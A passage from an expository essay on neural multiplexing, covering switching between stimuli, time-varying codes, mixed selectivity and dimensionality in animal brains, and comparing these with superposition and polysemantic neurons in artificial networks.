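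The problem is worse in hearing. Most location-sensitive auditory neurons in mammals fire more the closer a sound is to the axis of one ear, so the firing rate indicates the location. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes to a sound straight ahead and 50 to a sound far to the right. If both sounds play together, it can't fire both 10 and 50 spikes. If it fires 30, its response is the same as for a single sound somewhere in between. Listeners can usually tell that there are two sounds, although people and monkeys who see two targets at once sometimes look at a point between them. The neuron could preserve both sounds by responding at some times as it would to the first alone and at other times as it would to the second alone.

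### Telling switching from averaging

To test for switching, an experimenter presents sound A alone, sound B alone and the two together, many times each. Spike counts vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus doesn't. Researchers usually model this variation with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

If the neuron averages the two sounds, its counts on the combined trials follow a Poisson distribution with mean 30 and variance 30. If it instead responds to A on a random half of the trials and to B on the rest, the mean is still (10 + 50)/2 = 30, but the variance has two parts. The Poisson variation within each kind of trial contributes (10 + 50)/2 = 30, and the distance of each kind from the overall mean contributes 20² = 400. The total is 430. More generally, if the neuron responds to A on a fraction p of trials,

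variance = mean + p(1 − p)(λ_A − λ_B)²

where λ_A and λ_B are the mean counts for each sound alone.

Neuroscientists commonly average a neuron's response over repeated trials to remove noise. Here that hides the difference between the two neurons, because both average 30 and only the spread of their counts differs. A single trial can provide strong evidence. A count of 12 is about 450 times as probable if the neuron switches between signals as it is if the neuron averages them, and a count of 30 favours averaging by about 200 to 1.

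A large variance alone doesn't establish switching, since a neuron could be erratic for other reasons. Groh and colleagues therefore compare the combined trials with the counts for A alone and B alone. Their test calculates which of four explanations best fits the counts:

| Explanation | Counts when A and B play together | Mean and variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Always like A, or always like B | 10 and 10, or 50 and 50 |
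| Outside | Above both or below both | For example, 65 and 65 |
| Intermediate | Around one value between the two | For example, 30 and 30 |
| Mixture | Like A on some trials and like B on others | 30 and 430 |

Averaging and switching are harder to tell apart in real data than in this example. If the neuron fired 5 spikes to one sound and 8 to the other, the variance would be 6.5 under averaging and 8.75 under switching. That difference is about as large as the typical error in a variance estimated from 18 trials, the average number of combined trials in one of the experiments described below. The test excludes neurons whose responses to A and B are too similar.

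### Evidence from hearing and vision

Caruso and colleagues published the first results from this approach in 2018. They recorded from the inferior colliculus, the midbrain hearing centre, while monkeys heard two sounds from different places. The monkeys looked towards both sounds, so their brains had kept the two apart, though their eyes tended to stop slightly short. The team also tested a patch of the temporal cortex that responds mainly to faces. Jun and colleagues later reanalysed these recordings, counting only cases in which the best explanation was at least twice as likely as the next. The mixture was the best explanation in 67 per cent of these cases in the inferior colliculus and 38 per cent in the face patch.

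Jun and colleagues then looked for switching in V1. In one experiment, two small striped patches (gratings) appeared side by side. In the other, two larger gratings crossed at the same place and presumably looked like a single plaid. They counted spikes for 200 milliseconds. The mixture described the spike counts best in 33 per cent of the clear cases for separate gratings and in only 2 per cent for the plaid. Since the plaid also contained two gratings, the difference suggests that neurons switch between objects.

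However, the plaids were also larger, and the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still while viewing them. During the side-by-side trials, they were judging a third grating elsewhere on the screen. In a smaller set of recordings from V4, a later visual area, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still in both conditions, so the task was the same. A pattern associated with switching again appeared only when the objects were separate.

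That pattern appears in the correlations between neurons. Two neurons recorded together often both fire a little more than usual on the same trials. For single gratings and for plaids in V1, the median correlation was between 0.15 and 0.19. For separate gratings, the median was +0.25 for pairs that preferred the same grating and −0.05 for pairs that preferred different gratings. Among the pairs with the best evidence of switching, these medians were +0.49 and −0.14.

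The signs of the correlations are what we would expect if neurons tend to switch to the same object together. When two neurons with opposite preferences both respond to grating A, the one that prefers A fires more and the one that prefers B fires less. But the coordination is loose. If two neurons like the one in the example always switched together, their correlation would be 400/430, or 0.93, for the same preference and −0.93 for opposite preferences. (Neurons with fewer spikes would have weaker correlations, because random variation would make up a larger share of their total variation.) Groh and colleagues show one session with about ten switching V1 neurons in which, on every trial, some responded as if to A and others as if to B, so the group kept information about both objects even though each neuron carried information about only one at a time.

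Two studies support the general finding. Chen, Groh and Tokdar (2026), in *Spike count analysis for multiplexing inference (SCAMPI)*, added a category for spike counts that vary too much but don't match the responses to A and B alone. The older test could have mistaken these for switching. Their reanalysis still found switching, and again more of it for separate objects than for fused ones. Schmehl, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplexing of visual-auditory signals*, found fluctuating activity in the inferior colliculus when a sound came with a visual stimulus. The area also seemed to keep representing several sounds regardless of which one the animal located first, which is evidence against the idea that the fluctuations merely follow attention.

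### Switching within a trial

Spike counts can miss fast switching. Suppose the neuron spends exactly half of every trial on each sound. It then fires about 5 spikes during its time on A and 25 during its time on B, so the total has a mean of 30 and a variance of 30, just as if it had averaged. Groh and colleagues deal with this by dividing each trial into 50-millisecond bins and estimating a weight α for each bin:

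rate = α × (rate for A alone) + (1 − α) × (rate for B alone)

A neuron switches slowly if α stays near 0 or 1 throughout a trial, and switches within the trial if α swings back and forth. Recordings from both the inferior colliculus and the face patch included some neurons of the faster type, mostly among those whose total spike counts had looked intermediate. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the fluctuations may be faster than the early work suggested.

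An October 2026 preprint by Janis Hesse, Doris Tsao and colleagues describes much faster switching by a whole population of neurons. According to Starr's *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality* (2026), macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens, so that each eye could receive a different picture. A face appeared to one eye and stayed there while a second face appeared to the other. People in this situation see only the second face. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once through electrodes in regions that respond to faces. The activity alternated between the patterns for the two faces about 15 times a second. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports that each pattern lasted about 60 milliseconds in both the inferotemporal cortex and the prefrontal cortex.

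A 200-millisecond count would cover about three of these turns, so it would probably look like an average. The Chinese news report *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (侯, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos making a similar point about earlier experiments. Older equipment recorded one neuron at a time, so researchers had to average over trials and neurons, which probably hid switching on a scale of milliseconds. *A new no-report paradigm* (Hesse and Tsao, 2020) had already shown that a decoder could recover both the seen and the suppressed stimulus on single trials.

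The preprint is closer to the telephone engineer's method than the V1 results are, because the population as a whole seems to alternate between signals. But the evidence comes from only two macaques, which couldn't report what they saw, so the researchers inferred it from tests on people. The macaques' two eyes were also shown different pictures, which is unusual, and the alternation may be rarer when both eyes see the same scene.

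### What remains disputed

Some responses to combined stimuli can be explained without switching. In many experiments, a neuron's average response to two stimuli lies between its responses to each alone. The standard explanation, called normalisation, is that each stimulus reduces the response to the other. Groh and colleagues argue that some of these in-between responses may be an artefact of averaging over trials, but they have not shown how many, and the single or intermediate explanation best fits many neurons in their data. *The ferret higher visual cortex encodes different features of naturalistic motion* (Boubenec, 2026) found that a simple sum of responses explained most neurons' activity when moving patterns combined two or three components. This doesn't directly contradict the theory, because those components may have formed a single object, like the gratings in the plaid.

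It is also unclear whether switching occurs where it would be most useful. The theory addresses the problem of two stimuli that drive the same neuron, but usually only one of the two separate gratings lay inside a V1 neuron's receptive field, the region where a stimulus normally drives it. Groh and colleagues acknowledge that many of their data sets contain such cases. The main alternative theory is place coding, in which different neurons respond to different items. *Neural multiplexing vs place coding* (2026), subtitled "Multiplexing steps in when most needed", treats the two theories as complementary. If that is right, switching should be most common where the populations that respond to the two items overlap most.

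The fluctuations look real on present evidence, but nobody has shown that any brain area uses them, or found how a later area would identify which item a neuron is currently responding to. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. A telephone exchange works because the receiving end follows the same schedule as the switch. In these experiments, the researchers can sort the trials afterwards because they know how the neuron responds to A alone and B alone. The cause of the switching is also unknown. It could be the stimuli, a signal from elsewhere in the brain, or noise. Groh and colleagues concede that no experiment could show that switching never happens anywhere in the brain, and recommend comparing the evidence under different conditions instead. The best comparison of this kind so far is between separate gratings and plaids.

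### When the code itself changes

So far, the neuron has switched between items, but its code has stayed the same. In the example, 50 spikes always indicate the sound on the right. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found neurons whose code, the relation between the face and the firing rate, changes while the monkey looks at a single face.

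They showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, and recorded from two face patches, a middle one called ML and a later one called AM. An image-recognition network, AlexNet, supplied a description of each picture, which they reduced to 60 numbers, or features. They then modelled each neuron's response r as a weighted sum of the features:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

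The list of weights is the neuron's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its response rises. If a neuron used one fixed code, its axis should be the same whether the researchers calculated it from faces or from objects.

Shi and colleagues found that the two axes were unrelated when they averaged the responses from 50 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, which would help a neuron detect a face. The face axes pointed in many different directions.

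A finer analysis, using a 20-millisecond sliding window, explained the difference. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds, the face axis pointed the same way as the object axis. At about 100 milliseconds it reversed along the two main dimensions of the space, and the reversal took less than 20 milliseconds across the population. The flip was clear in 62 per cent of neurons in ML and 57 per cent in AM. It came later in AM, which suggests that ML does not depend on feedback from AM to make the change. The neurons also began to respond to finer features that distinguish faces, and the researchers could reconstruct a face's identity better from this later activity. The code for other objects did not change. Shi and colleagues conclude that these neurons first detect a face and then help to identify it, and that their time-averaged result "probably reflected temporal blurring".

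### Decoding moment by moment

A simple example shows what such a flip does to a decoder. Let x measure how far a face lies along some feature, and suppose a neuron fires at 20 + 10x spikes per second for the first 40 per cent of its response and at 20 − 10x for the rest. The average over the whole response is 20 − 2x, so a decoder fitted to averages would learn the rule

x̂ = (20 − r)/2

For a face with x = 1, the average rate is 18 and the decoder correctly gives 1. But the neuron fires at 30 early on, when the decoder gives −5, and at 10 later, when the decoder gives +5, so the decoder is wrong in both phases. If the two phases were equally long, the average would be 20 for every face, and the neuron would seem to carry no information about x.

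To avoid this, researchers fit and test a separate decoder in each short window. They can then test each decoder in all the other windows too. If a decoder from 80 milliseconds still works at 200, the code is stable over that period. If it falls to chance while a newly fitted decoder succeeds, the information is still there in another form. For a choice between two categories, accuracy far below 50 per cent suggests that the code has reversed. (Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison between the preferred axes at every pair of times.)

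Because short windows contain few spikes, this method needs many neurons or many trials. Neurons can also encode different features at different times. In the ferret experiment, Boubenec reports that neurons encoded the orientation and spatial detail of a moving pattern within 190 milliseconds, but its direction only later. A decoder for direction could therefore fail in an early window and succeed in a late one.

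Fitting a decoder to each time window works for the face neurons because they all switch at about the same time after the picture appears. It doesn't work for a neuron that switches between two sounds at unpredictable times. Even a 20-millisecond window, averaged over trials, would mix responses to one sound with responses to the other. The researcher has to identify which sound the neuron is responding to at each moment in each trial, usually from many neurons recorded at once. A decoder fitted to each sound alone can then still work, because the code for each sound hasn't changed.

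An animal can hold a goal for several seconds while its neurons change how they encode it, so a decoder fitted to activity averaged over the whole period could miss a goal that was present throughout. The same problem can arise across token positions in a language model. A probe may detect a goal at particular tokens even if it fails on activations averaged over the text, and a probe that works at the last token may not work at earlier ones.

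## Mixed selectivity: one firing rate that depends on several variables

The touch neurons sent amplitude and frequency through different properties of one spike train, and the auditory neurons seemed to send two sounds at different times. Many neurons instead have a firing rate that depends on two or more variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, consider it the rule in the cortex. Neurons that follow a single variable occur mainly where sensory signals come in and where movement commands go out.

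Their example is a mouse that finds an unfamiliar fruit. The mouse is wary of it, but will eat it more readily after smelling the same fruit on another mouse's breath. Let a stand for the fruit in front of the mouse and b for the smell on the other mouse's breath, with 0 for banana and 1 for strawberry. The mouse should eat when a and b match.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

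With two variables that each take two values, there are four conditions. The following formula can reproduce any set of average firing rates for them:

r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

Here r is the neuron's rate and the c's are constants that differ from neuron to neuron. A neuron has pure selectivity if its rate depends on only one of the variables, so that c₃ and either c₁ or c₂ are zero. It has linear mixed selectivity if c₁ and c₂ are both nonzero but c₃ is zero, because the two effects then add up. If c₃ is nonzero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

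| Selectivity | Example | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 + 20a | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Linear mixed | 10 + 10a + 10b | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 10 + 20ab | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A strawberry adds 10 spikes per second to the linear neuron's rate whatever the mouse smelled before. It adds 20 to the nonlinear neuron's rate after strawberry breath and nothing after banana breath. In real recordings, researchers fit the formula to a neuron's responses and check whether the product term improves predictions on trials they left out of the fit.

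A neuron with an ordinary threshold can compute the product ab. Suppose it receives one unit of input when a is 1 and another when b is 1, and fires only when the total exceeds one unit. Its output is ReLU(a + b − 1), which, like ab, is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. If another input kept the neuron above its threshold for all four combinations of a and b, it would mix them linearly instead. Units in artificial networks work in much the same way, so Tye and colleagues regard mixed selectivity as almost unavoidable there too.

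Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed depends on the variables the experimenter chooses. A neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward has mixed selectivity for those variables, but it may be a pure neuron for the value of an action, as Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) point out in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. Conversely, some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested with enough variables, according to Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*.

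### Why one mixed neuron is ambiguous

When the linear mixed neuron in the table fires at 20 spikes per second, its rate is as ambiguous as that of the visual neuron that responded to both brightness and size. The mouse may be facing a strawberry after smelling banana, or a banana after smelling strawberry. Unequal weights would give the four conditions different average rates, but spike counts vary so much between trials that a single response would often still fit more than one condition. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* gives this ambiguity as a reason researchers have struggled to interpret single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour.

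Multiplexing in a single neuron, as in touch, needs two separate readouts, and a mixed neuron's rate is only one number. A second neuron with different weights solves the problem. If r₁ = 10 + 10a + 10b and r₂ = 20 + 10a − 10b, then

a = (r₁ + r₂ − 30)/20 and b = (r₁ − r₂ + 10)/20

Each of these readouts is unaffected by the other variable, so the pair of neurons multiplexes a and b even though neither neuron does so alone. Both readouts are weighted sums, like the one that recovered the dial setting from the thermostat's hidden units. If weighted sums can undo linear mixing, what does the brain gain from nonlinear mixing?

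### The exclusive-or problem

In the simplest model, a downstream neuron is a linear readout. Like a linear probe, it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and it fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each task specifies which of the four conditions should make it fire, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. With one input neuron for a and another for b, a linear readout can perform 14 of them. For example, it fires for every strawberry if the weights are 1 and 0 and the threshold is 0.5. It fires only for a strawberry after strawberry breath if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5.

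The two sortings the readout can't produce are the ones the mouse needs: firing when a and b differ, known as exclusive-or (XOR), and firing when they match. To fire when the variables differ, the readout needs two weights each greater than the threshold θ, so their sum must exceed 2θ. To stay silent when both variables are 0, it needs a threshold of at least zero. To stay silent when both are 1, it needs weights that add up to no more than θ. No weights can satisfy all these conditions. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out matching.

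Now add a nonlinear mixed neuron whose rate is ab. Exclusive-or becomes a weighted sum:

XOR = a + b − 2ab

The result is 0 when both variables are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. All 16 sortings are now possible. If f₁₀ is the output we want for a = 1 and b = 0, and so on for the other conditions, the readout is

f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)a + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)b + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)ab

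Adding a linear mixed neuron instead would leave the number at 14, because its rate is a weighted sum of a and b. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial network. Its middle layer had random connections to the inputs, and that layer's mixed responses let a linear readout make sortings it could not make from the inputs directly.

### Dimensionality

We can picture the difference by plotting the rates of three neurons along three axes, so that each condition becomes a point. If the neurons' rates are a, b and (a + b)/2, all four points lie on a plane. If the third neuron's rate is ab instead, the points are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1), which are the corners of a tetrahedron, so no plane contains them all. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains the dimensionality of a representation as the smallest number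 of coordinates that can specify all its points. It is two in the flat case and three for the tetrahedron. A linear readout divides the space with a flat surface, and it can separate the points in more ways when they spread over more dimensions.

The gain from mixed selectivity grows quickly with the number of variables. Three binary variables give eight conditions, which can be sorted into two groups in 256 ways. If each neuron responds to only one variable, a linear readout can make only 104 of these sortings. With four variables, it can make 1,882 out of 65,536, less than 3 per cent.

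Nonlinear mixing helps only if neurons mix the variables in different ways. To support all 256 sortings of three variables a, b and c, the population needs to cover the products ab, ac, bc and abc as well as the variables themselves. Kaufman and colleagues note that if every neuron had the same nonlinear component, recording more neurons would not increase the dimensionality.

### Monkeys that remembered sequences of objects

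The best-known evidence that animals use mixed selectivity dates from 2013, when Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Individual neurons responded to varied, seemingly disordered mixtures of the task's variables. When the researchers removed individual neurons' selectivity to one aspect of the task, they could still decode that aspect from the population.

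The fruit example shows how this is possible. Suppose one neuron fires when a and b differ, and another follows b. Averaged over the two breath smells, neither neuron fires more for strawberries than for bananas, so an experimenter who tested each neuron separately would find no selectivity to the fruit. But the two firing rates together identify all four conditions. For example, if the first neuron fires and the second is silent, the fruit must be a strawberry.

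No linear readout, including a linear probe, can decode the fruit directly from these two neurons. Each neuron's average rate is the same for both fruits, so the average of any weighted sum of their rates is the same too. The decoder has to identify the condition first and then look up which fruit belongs to it.

Rigotti and colleagues also found that the dimensionality of the population's activity collapsed on trials where the monkeys made a mistake. This links the nonlinear mixing to behaviour, which successful decoding alone would not do, but only by correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could have both reduced the dimensionality and caused the mistake.

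### Specialists and generalists in the mouse cortex

The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a long dispute that bears on how common mixed selectivity is outside the prefrontal cortex. Some researchers had found neurons that seemed dedicated to one job, such as detecting movement in one direction. Others objected that recording with a single electrode tends to miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of stimuli.

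Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during one task. *Nature* published the final version in July 2026. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture from the side of a screen to the centre, and received water if they turned it the right way. In each block of trials that the researchers used for the comparison of neurons, the picture appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time. The researchers summarised the responses of each of 13,733 neurons with eight numbers, one for each of eight variables:

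- the type of block
- the side on which the picture appeared, and its contrast
- the mouse's choice and its outcome
- the movement of the wheel and of the whiskers, and licking

Each neuron is then a point in an eight-dimensional space. If a region contains specialised groups of neurons, they should form separate clusters. Clustering software finds clusters even in data that has none, so the researchers compared each region with random data that had the same averages and correlations. They tested only regions with at least 50 suitable neurons. Three regions had significantly better clusters than the random data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and a part of the primary touch area. Clustering was weaker in regions further from the senses.

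The Zuckerman Institute's statement about the published study, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, also describes specialists as exceptions. But even neurons in a specialised group can respond to more than one variable. One group in the primary visual area responded to a combination of the picture's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar case in rat frontal cortex, where the neurons formed clear clusters but researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

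Posani and colleagues also measured how many ways of sorting conditions into two groups a linear decoder could learn. They defined 16 conditions from four variables and merged any that a decoder couldn't tell apart, which left between 5 and 16 in each region. They then split these into two equal groups in many random ways and trained a linear decoder on each split. The shattering dimensionality is the share of splits on which the decoder succeeded. In almost every region, it was about 90 per cent or more.

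This is impressive evidence of flexibility, though success required only 65 per cent accuracy, when guessing gives 50. The merging also means that the score covers only the distinctions a region makes, so a region that represented few conditions could score as highly as one that represented all 16.

Other studies suggest that the amount of mixing varies with the brain area and the variables. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in the prefrontal than the parietal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. Vaccari and colleagues cite recordings from the parietal cortex of a person with tetraplegia. Different groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder, but neurons within each group mixed the side of the body with whether the person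 was imagining or attempting a movement.

### Fewer errors for the same cost

Nonlinear mixing might be useful even if no downstream neuron had to compute exclusive-or. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that it protects information against noise.

Suppose a stimulus is either red or blue and either a square or a triangle. A pure code has four neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red square activates two of them. A fully mixed code also has four neurons, one for each combination, so a red square activates only one. Johnston and colleagues measure the resources a response uses by summing the squared spike counts. If each active neuron in the pure code fires 10 spikes, the total is 10² + 10² = 200. With the same total, the active neuron in the mixed code can fire about 14 spikes.

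When the red square changes to a red triangle, one neuron in the pure code falls from 10 spikes to 0 and another rises from 0 to 10, so the distance between the two responses is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. In the mixed code, one neuron falls from 14 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 14, so the distance is 20. Noise causes an error when it pushes the response more than halfway towards that of another stimulus. If each neuron's spike count varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2, the best possible decoder makes an error about once in 2,500 trials with the pure code and less than once in a million with the mixed code.

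In general, if a stimulus has K features and each neuron responds to a combination of O of them,

(smallest distance)² / cost = 2O/K

so more mixing always separates the responses further for the same cost. The drawback is the number of neurons. With six features that each take ten values, a pure code needs 60 neurons and a fully mixed one needs a million. Johnston and colleagues show that when there are many features, codes that mix most of them do nearly as well with fewer neurons.

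Fully mixed codes also make larger errors. A pure code is more likely to confuse a line at 90 degrees with one that shares most of its other features, whereas a fully mixed code with narrow tuning may confuse it with any other stimulus. If the neurons instead respond to a range of similar values, these errors become smaller but somewhat more frequent.

The advantage also depends on where the noise comes from, because some kinds of input noise cause more errors in mixed codes than in pure ones. Kaufman and colleagues add that nonlinear mixing can make a representation more sensitive to noise, because a modest change in firing rates may correspond to a very different condition. Johnston and colleagues cite recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys categorising moving patterns as evidence that brains do use mixing for reliability. The neurons mixed two features nonlinearly, even though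 this provided no new linear readout that was useful for the task.

### Too many mixtures

V binary variables can combine to form 2^V conditions, so 20 variables produce more than a million. A population that kept all of them fully separable would need about as many neurons as conditions. Artificial networks can also have more features to represent than units, and one way to represent them all is superposition, in which features have overlapping directions in activation space.

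Tye and colleagues argue that the brain can manage with far fewer neurons because an animal rarely needs all its variables at once. Suppose one task uses ten of the 20 variables and another task uses the other ten. Mixing each set separately requires only 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons. The brain would then need gating, a way to choose which variables reach the mixing neurons in each task.

They propose two mechanisms that could work together. In the first, an oscillation can bring the neurons for two features closer to their firing threshold at the same moments as the downstream neuron, which makes it easier for that neuron to combine their signals. In another context, the oscillation would favour a different pair. The second mechanism uses neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how easily neurons fire. Only neurons with the right receptors respond, so a change in concentration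 can bring in one group and leave out another. These effects can begin within hundreds of milliseconds and last for hours.

Some evidence supports the parts of this proposal. Tye and colleagues cite work in which more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex strengthened signals about unpleasant events, but not rewards, in neurons that project to one region of the brainstem. Prefrontal neurons that project elsewhere became less active. This shows that a neuromodulator can select signals, but not that it selects which variables a population mixes. The evidence that oscillations route signals in real brains is also weaker than the evidence from simulations, as the work on frequency-division multiplexing showed. If gating does work this way, a decoder fit during one task could fail in another because different variables would reach the same neurons.

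### Flexibility against generalisation

Nonlinear mixing also makes it harder to apply what a decoder has learned in one condition to another. In the formula for the firing rate, changing a from 0 to 1 changes the rate by

c₁ + c₃b

For a linear neuron, c₃ is zero, so a strawberry always changes the rate by c₁. For a nonlinear neuron with c₁ = 10 and c₃ = −20, a strawberry raises the rate by 10 after banana breath and lowers it by 10 after strawberry breath. A decoder that learned to recognise fruit from this neuron using only trials with banana breath would be wrong about every fruit after strawberry breath. In a large population with random mixtures, the accuracy of a decoder trained the same way would fall to about chance.

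A population can support both generalisation and exclusive-or. If a neuron has the rate 10 + 20a + 20b + 2ab, strawberries raise its rate by 20 or 22, depending on the other variable, so a decoder would generalise well. Because c₃ is not zero, a population that includes this neuron along with pure ones can still support exclusive-or, if there is little enough noise. Posani and colleagues likewise note that a representation can have high shattering dimensionality and still generalise.

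Learning may shift the balance. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons while two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus, then a square or a diamond, and received a reward only after blue and square or green and diamond. They only had to keep their eyes still, but they looked away more often on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they were learning.

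Early in training, the neurons mixed colour, shape and their combination almost at random, and the researchers could decode all three. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the combination that predicted the reward was as easy to decode as before. The width of the shapes, which had never mattered, also became harder to decode. Mean decoding accuracy fell across the 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four, as we would expect if the representation had lost dimensions. When the researchers later introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, the neurons came to represent the old and new combinations along a shared axis, so one readout could decode both.

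The monkeys still had to use colour, since the rule depends on it. But their prefrontal neurons represented the result of combining colour and shape more clearly than colour itself, so a researcher who looked for colour only in those neurons, and only after training, could have underestimated its role in the monkeys' behaviour.

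## What corresponds to these codes in artificial networks

A unit in a language model outputs one number per token, which is most like a firing rate. The unit produces no spikes within a token, so codes based on spike spacing, synchrony or phase have no direct counterpart. But units do respond to mixtures of variables, a layer's activations can all grow or shrink together, and each unit produces a sequence of activations over a text.

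### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to use superposition, the overlapping directions that let a network represent more features than it has units. Their networks received a list of artificial features, compressed it into a shorter list of hidden activations, and tried to reconstruct the original. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

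h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the list of hidden activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a list of constants. The columns of the weight matrix W are the directions that the network gives to the features.

Suppose there are three features but only two hidden units. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart:

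W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, with that feature's direction as the weights. If an active feature has the value 1 and the constants are zero, the results are:

| Active features | Hidden activations | Sums for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
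| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the ReLU turns the two false readings of −0.5 into zeros. When two features are active, each appears at half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none are active.

Whether the third feature is worth this interference depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 50 per cent if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues found that networks used superposition when features were sparse (rarely active). When features were always active, the networks gave the most important ones their own perpendicular directions and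 ignored the rest. Networks without the ReLU did the same no matter how sparse the features were, because they could not remove the false readings.

In the triangle, each feature has two thirds of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues also found pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with half a dimension each, and pentagons, in which each feature has two fifths. They suspected that such shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. These shapes are less necessary in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions.

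A linear probe can read a feature accurately despite superposition. If the three features are either on or off, the probe can detect feature 1 by checking whether the sum for that feature exceeds 0.25. It will be wrong only when all three are on, which happens on one input in 8,000 if each is independently on 5 per cent of the time.

However, a target that lasted for a whole text would not be sparse. It would be active alongside everything else the model represented, so any overlap between its direction and others would cause constant interference. In the toy model, when one of five features was active more often than the rest, the directions of the other four moved away from it. If large networks behave similarly, the direction of an important target that is active most of the time might barely overlap with others, which would make the target easier to read than a rare feature.

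### Polysemantic units without superposition

The first hidden unit in the triangle has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units, but there are others.

A network may mix features within units even when it has enough units to represent each one separately. For example, two units could represent features x and y as x + y and x − y. This is linear mixed selectivity, and as with the mouse's fruit and smell, weighted sums of the two units recover both features exactly, no matter how often the features occur together.

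Units may also mix features because a calculation requires it. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A unit that computes the first square responds strongly if either number is large, which would puzzle a researcher who varied one number at a time. The unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity, but the network still represents only two features.

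Finally, a unit may represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A unit that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond when the gas became warmer and also when two separate gases mixed. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see these as unrelated triggers.

Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity have opposite effects on dimensionality, though they are easy to confuse. In the mouse example, adding a neuron with firing rate ab spread two variables over three dimensions. The triangle squeezes three features into two dimensions, and its hidden units mix them linearly. One network can do both, in different layers or in the same one.

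Two studies from November 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than commonly thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead.

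These results fit the sparsity argument, since features that share a neuron interfere little if they rarely occur together. They also mean that such a neuron is usually not multiplexing at any given token. It is more like the auditory neurons that seemed to respond to one sound at a time, except that those neurons switched between sounds while both were playing. To interpret the neuron's activation, we still need other units or the text to determine which of its meanings applies.

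### Unrelated words in the human hippocampus

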